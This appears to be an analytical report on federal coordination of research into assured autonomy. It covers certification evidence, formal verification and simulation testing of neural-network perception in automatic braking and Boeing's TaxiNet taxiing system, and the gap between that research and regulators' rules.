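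The assurance facet would then require the engineers to make an explicit claim, such as that full braking always begins within 0.57 seconds under those conditions. They would need evidence, such as track tests and a calculation of the software's longest possible running time, and an argument connecting that evidence to the claim. A hundred successful stops on dry asphalt would provide little evidence about braking on a wet road, and writing out the argument makes that gap easier to see. The framework gives engineers and regulators a shared structure for this reasoning, but it does not settle how much evidence is enough for a particular car.

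NIST has continued this sort of work. The 2024 list includes its guidance on securing operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. The May 2026 budget supplement lists standards development, including methods of assurance, as one of five focus areas for CNPS.

DoD has been more involved in leading the working group and running its own research. NSA provides the chair and has projects on formal methods for complex systems. DARPA's entry in the 2024 list is PROVERS, a program to build automated proof tools that ordinary software developers can use. DoD can also fund university research directly, so it probably had less to gain from joining an NSF competition than a small funder such as the Federal Highway Administration did. Its officials also would not have needed a formal partnership to help NSF judge proposals, since NITRD agencies were already reviewing one another's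 proposals by 2007.

PROVERS also appears in the cybersecurity working group's part of the 2024 document, so adding up the programs listed under each group would overstate the total.

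## What assured autonomy means, and whether coordination brings it closer

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence such as proofs, tests and analysis, that a system will behave as required. Assured autonomy means having that evidence for a machine that operates without a human in control, even if part of its behavior comes from training data.

| Term | Meaning | For a car that brakes by itself |
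|---|---|---|
| Safety | The system does not cause unacceptable harm | The car stops before the obstacle and does not brake violently for no reason |
| Security | The system keeps its required properties under attack | An intruder cannot disable the brakes over a wireless link |
| Reliability | The system does its job consistently over time | The brakes respond to every command, year after year |
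| Verification | Showing that a system meets its written specification | A proof that the software commands full braking whenever the measured gap is too short |
| Certification | Confirming stated properties and recording them in a certificate, usually through an independent party | A test laboratory examines the evidence and signs off |

A system can have one of these properties without another. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives the example of a railway signal. A wrong "stop" only delays trains, so a railway might tolerate one every 10,000 hours, but it might tolerate a wrong "go" only once every 100 million hours. A signal that often sticks on "stop" is unreliable but fairly safe.

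Verified software can also be unsafe. When an Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy winds in 1993, its software blocked reverse thrust until both main landing gears were compressed, which the designers had taken as the sign that the plane was on the ground. The plane slid on a film of water for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, and it overran the runway. The software met its specification perfectly, but the specification was wrong about landings. (The official accident report noted the software's deficiencies but blamed the crew for not aborting the landing.)

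### The 2007 study

NITRD's HCSS Coordinating Group started the discussions that led to the study. Four of the group's agencies paid for it: NSF, NSA, the Office of Naval Research and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, appointed 13 experts to examine how certification worked. Certifiers at the time relied more on the developer's process than on the properties of the finished software.

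The committee wanted to treat software as "guilty until proven innocent" and asked developers for "explicit claims, evidence, and expertise." Claims and evidence work much as they do in NIST's later framework. The committee wanted each claim to include how often the system may fail, and outsiders to be able to check the argument, called a dependability case, that connects the evidence to the claim. Developers needed expertise because the committee let them choose their own methods, and they had to know which ones suit the problem.

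Testing alone is rarely enough to support the strictest claims. To establish with 95 percent confidence that the railway signal gives a wrong "go" no more than once in 100 million hours, engineers would need about 300 million hours of testing without a wrong "go". With 1,000 signals running day and night, that would take 34 years, and any change to the software would put the result in doubt.

The committee proposed adding mathematical analysis and keeping critical software simple. If a small component can guarantee a property whatever the rest of the system does, engineers need strong evidence only for that component. The National Research Council noted that formal methods had proved effective only for small and medium-sized critical systems.

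The study's main weakness, which the committee admitted, is that it found little data on how often software failed or which development methods worked. Its advice therefore rests largely on expert judgment.

### Why learned components are harder

DARPA's Assured Autonomy program addressed safety assurance for what the agency calls learning-enabled cyber-physical systems. DARPA told prospective researchers in a briefing that engineers could assure the safety of a braking system in which the driver's pedal sends an electronic signal to the brakes, but not of one that avoids collisions automatically using a camera, a trained neural network and a controller that adapts to the car.

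A car's vision system is hard to verify because there is no full specification to check it against. Engineers can write down how hard the brakes should press for a given distance and speed, but they can't write a complete rule for which arrangements of pixels show a stopped car 40 metres away, so they train a network on example images instead.

The surroundings also change in ways the training examples may not cover, such as rain, low sun or an unfamiliar vehicle. A neural network is large and complex, whereas the 2007 committee recommended small, simple components. Retraining can change its response to every image, including those it handled correctly before. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, existing approaches assumed that a system stopped learning once it was in use. The program therefore aimed for "continual assurance", which combines evidence gathered at design time with monitoring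 during operation.

### Proofs about a camera that does not exist

Formal verification ideally shows that a system is safe in every situation a mathematical model covers. For a camera-based controller, the model has to include every image the camera might produce, so researchers replace the camera with a program that generates images.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) applied this to automatic braking. They divided the possible combinations of starting distance (up to 60 metres from the obstacle) and speed (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells. For each cell, their software first searched for a crash. If it found none, it calculated bounds on everything the car could do, to prove that a crash was impossible.

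With a grayscale image generator from earlier research, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464. The best earlier method had left 38 percent of the cells undecided. In a little over 3,000 cells, the car starts too fast and too close to stop even with the benchmark's maximum braking, so most of the failures are not caused by the network.

With a more realistic color generator, the team settled about 82 percent of the cells. But the images were only 32 pixels square and came from a simulator, and no proof connects the generator to a real camera.

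The experiment also showed that engineers may have to choose between a more accurate network and one they can verify more fully. With a perception network of 98,000 parameters, the team verified 120 cells in about 10 hours of computing on a specialized chip. A different design with 1.73 million parameters estimated distances more than twice as accurately, but the team could verify only 10 cells in the same time.

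### Backups that can take over

Another approach is to limit what the learned controller can do, since engineers cannot fully verify it. In the Simplex architecture, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes, a high-performance but unverified controller normally runs the machine. A monitor watches for danger and switches control to a simple, verified backup while there is still time to avoid it. This closely follows the 2007 committee's advice, since only the monitor, the switch and the backup need strong evidence. The similarity is probably not a coincidence, because Lui Sha, whose work on Simplex dates from at least 2001, sat on the committee.

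The car in the earlier braking example, traveling at 20 metres per second, needs 28.6 metres to stop on a dry road. If the backup needs 0.2 seconds to take effect, the monitor must hand over control while the gap is at least 32.6 metres. On the wet road, the gap must be at least 44 metres, so a monitor set for dry asphalt would act too late.

Setting the threshold for the worst road is safer but makes the backup interrupt the learned controller more often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains more generally that the learned controller has only as much freedom as the backup's certified safe region allows. The monitor also needs trustworthy measurements. If it used the same camera and network as the main controller, one mistake could make both fail.

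### Searching for failures: TaxiNet

Engineers can also simulate the whole system and search for conditions in which it fails. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system built for the DARPA program. A neural network used images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the plane's position and angle relative to the runway centerline, and a conventional controller steered.

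Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centerline. The researchers used the VerifAI toolkit to vary the starting position, angle, clouds, rain and time of day in a flight simulator. Because some runs started up to 8 metres off the centerline, they gave the plane 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the relaxed rule only 55.2 percent of the time and left the runway in 9.1 percent. It performed poorly in the dim light of early morning and near an intersection where another runway hid the markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, even though the images were bright. The researchers noticed that the plane's own shadow entered the picture after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behavior disappeared.

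The failed runs were also repeated with the controller using the plane's true position instead of the network's estimate. Every run then met the rule, so the network's estimates had caused the failures.

Finally, they retrained the network with new sets of images, each the same size as the original.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs meeting the relaxed rule | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
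| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version improved near the intersection but did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the team took the network trained on random conditions and trained it further with added intersection images. Its success rate fell from 82 to 73 percent. Retraining a neural network to fix a known failure can make it perform worse overall, so an argument for its safety has to be checked again after every change.

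The researchers called a 14 percent failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, though Boeing never intended this prototype for deployment. The search was very good at finding and explaining failures, but it could not show that none remained. The percentages apply only to the mix of conditions the team simulated.

The acknowledgements list four NSF grants, two DARPA programs (including Assured Autonomy), and support from Toyota and Berkeley Deep Drive. They do not name the NSF programs that made the grants, but at least one grant, for a project called VeHICaL, was probably a CPS award.

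### From finding failures to building a case

Later research has tried to turn results like these into stronger arguments. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimated the plane's heading correctly for 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones. A single average would hide that difference, so they modeled each kind of lighting separately and derived rules that bound the chance of failure even when the order of bright and dark conditions is unknown.

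Two of the TaxiNet researchers, Fremont and Seshia, later worked on software for assembling an entire safety argument. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a car that measures the distance ahead in three ways. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a neural network, has no guarantee. The car uses the middle of the three readings.

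When both guarantees apply, the middle reading must be accurate, however wrong the camera is. If the camera gives the highest or lowest reading, the middle one comes from the radar or the laser, and if the camera's reading is in the middle, it lies between two accurate ones. The engineers can prove this part and use simulations for narrow vehicles and bad weather. The software records which conclusions depend on proofs, tests or manufacturers' promises, which is close to the dependability case that the 2007 committee wanted. If a manufacturer's promise is false, any conclusion that relies on it may be wrong.

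Simulation is also becoming more efficient. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, simulated straight roads, curves, intersections and roundabouts separately, then combined the results to estimate how a car would perform on longer routes. In 15 minutes of simulation for each test, their method produced 14.6 times as many runs on average as simulating whole routes, and its estimates were somewhat more accurate. When both methods had the same total computing time, their accuracy was almost identical. The advantage comes from reusing short simulations for many routes.

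Aircraft taxiing has become a standard test problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark based on a taxiing controller that takes images as input.

### Does coordination help?

The case for coordinating this research through NITRD depends on different industries sharing the same assurance problems, so that basic research can serve them all. It also depends on the working group and joint grants getting the results to the agencies responsible for those industries, and on those agencies turning the results into tests, standards or certification evidence. If any of these conditions isn't met, the research may still be good, but coordination will have done little to make autonomous machines safer.

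The evidence that industries share these problems is strong. Akinwande and colleagues applied one mathematical framework to a taxiing plane and a braking car, and Vin and colleagues applied theirs to a car and a drone. But each industry has its own rules. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, reports that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. A method for checking neural networks will be of little use where the regulator does not want them used.

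The 2007 committee accepted that no single certification system would suit every industry, but said industries could set different requirements and still share a way of arguing from evidence. That is convincing for research methods, but each regulator still has to decide what evidence it will accept.

Basic research is slow to produce usable results, but agencies must defend their budgets every year. The 2007 committee hoped that "10 or 20 years from now" rational arguments would justify ambitious and potentially dangerous new systems. Nineteen years later, researchers are proving results about tiny simulated images. Simplex is a more encouraging example. The research dates from at least 2001, and engineers have since applied the idea to aircraft flight control and spacecraft. Slow results are a reason to judge this research over decades, but they also make it hard to tell whether the work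 needs more time or has failed.

Results reach agencies, but often through people rather than formal joint programs. *Justifiable Confidence?* (2007), from SoS-VO's online archive for security researchers, records a presentation of the 2007 study at that year's HCSS conference. David Corman of Boeing reviewed the study before publication and is probably the David Corman who later helped run NSF's CPS program. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Assured Autonomy* (2022) names William Martin, probably the William Bradley Martin who chairs the working group, as the DARPA program's lead. Two of Watson's co-authors were contractors at NASA's Ames center.

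According to *Formal Methods at Scale*, on the cyber-physical research community's website CPS-VO, a National Science and Technology Council subcommittee on cyber operations research convened two one-day workshops of invited experts in 2019. The Virginia meeting included speakers from NSA, DARPA, Microsoft, Facebook and Collins Aerospace. A summary on SoS-VO lists successful industrial uses of formal methods and reports a high return on investment. Since the organizers invited people who already knew and used these methods, the meetings are better evidence that the methods can work than that most companies would benefit from them.

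The 2007 study is the best evidence that the working group, which has no research money, can do more than encourage people to do what they might have done anyway. A coordinating group started the study, and several agencies paid for it. TaxiNet is weaker evidence. NSF and DARPA both supported the work, but DARPA was not a named partner in the CPS program's joint solicitations, so the researchers probably combined the money themselves.

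NSF's program on safe machine learning, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), was separate from the CPS program, and its named partners were two philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Cooper (2024) reported that 11 projects would share $10.9 million. NSF has since archived the solicitation. This suggests that an outside funder can shape federal research at least as directly as a working group can.

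The last step, from research to rules, is the weakest. At the CPS program's 2022 meeting of grant recipients, one session still included the question of what would speed up the certification of AI-enabled systems, according to slides in CPS-VO's *Intelligent Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022).

Aviation has moved furthest since then. *GURU* cites FAA guidance from 2024, European guidance from 2024 and 2026, and a joint standard that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing. All of these require learned components to be independently verified during development. That fits the researchers' aims, but half of this work is European, and none of it is known to have come from CPS grants. The joint standard also governs the development process, and the 2007 committee considered evidence about the process weaker than a direct argument about the product.

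For road vehicles, the link is even harder to find. Vin and colleagues had to imagine a rule for their braking argument to satisfy, and they left blanks for the minimum distance, success rate and confidence level.

No published study appears to trace CPS grants forward to a regulator's decision, or a certified system back to the research behind it. The presidential advisers' reviews of 2007 and 2010 looked mainly at how well the agencies worked together, which does not show whether systems such as car brakes became safer. A useful study could start with the evidence manufacturers have submitted for automated systems, identify the methods behind it, and find out who funded those methods and how the manufacturers learned of them.
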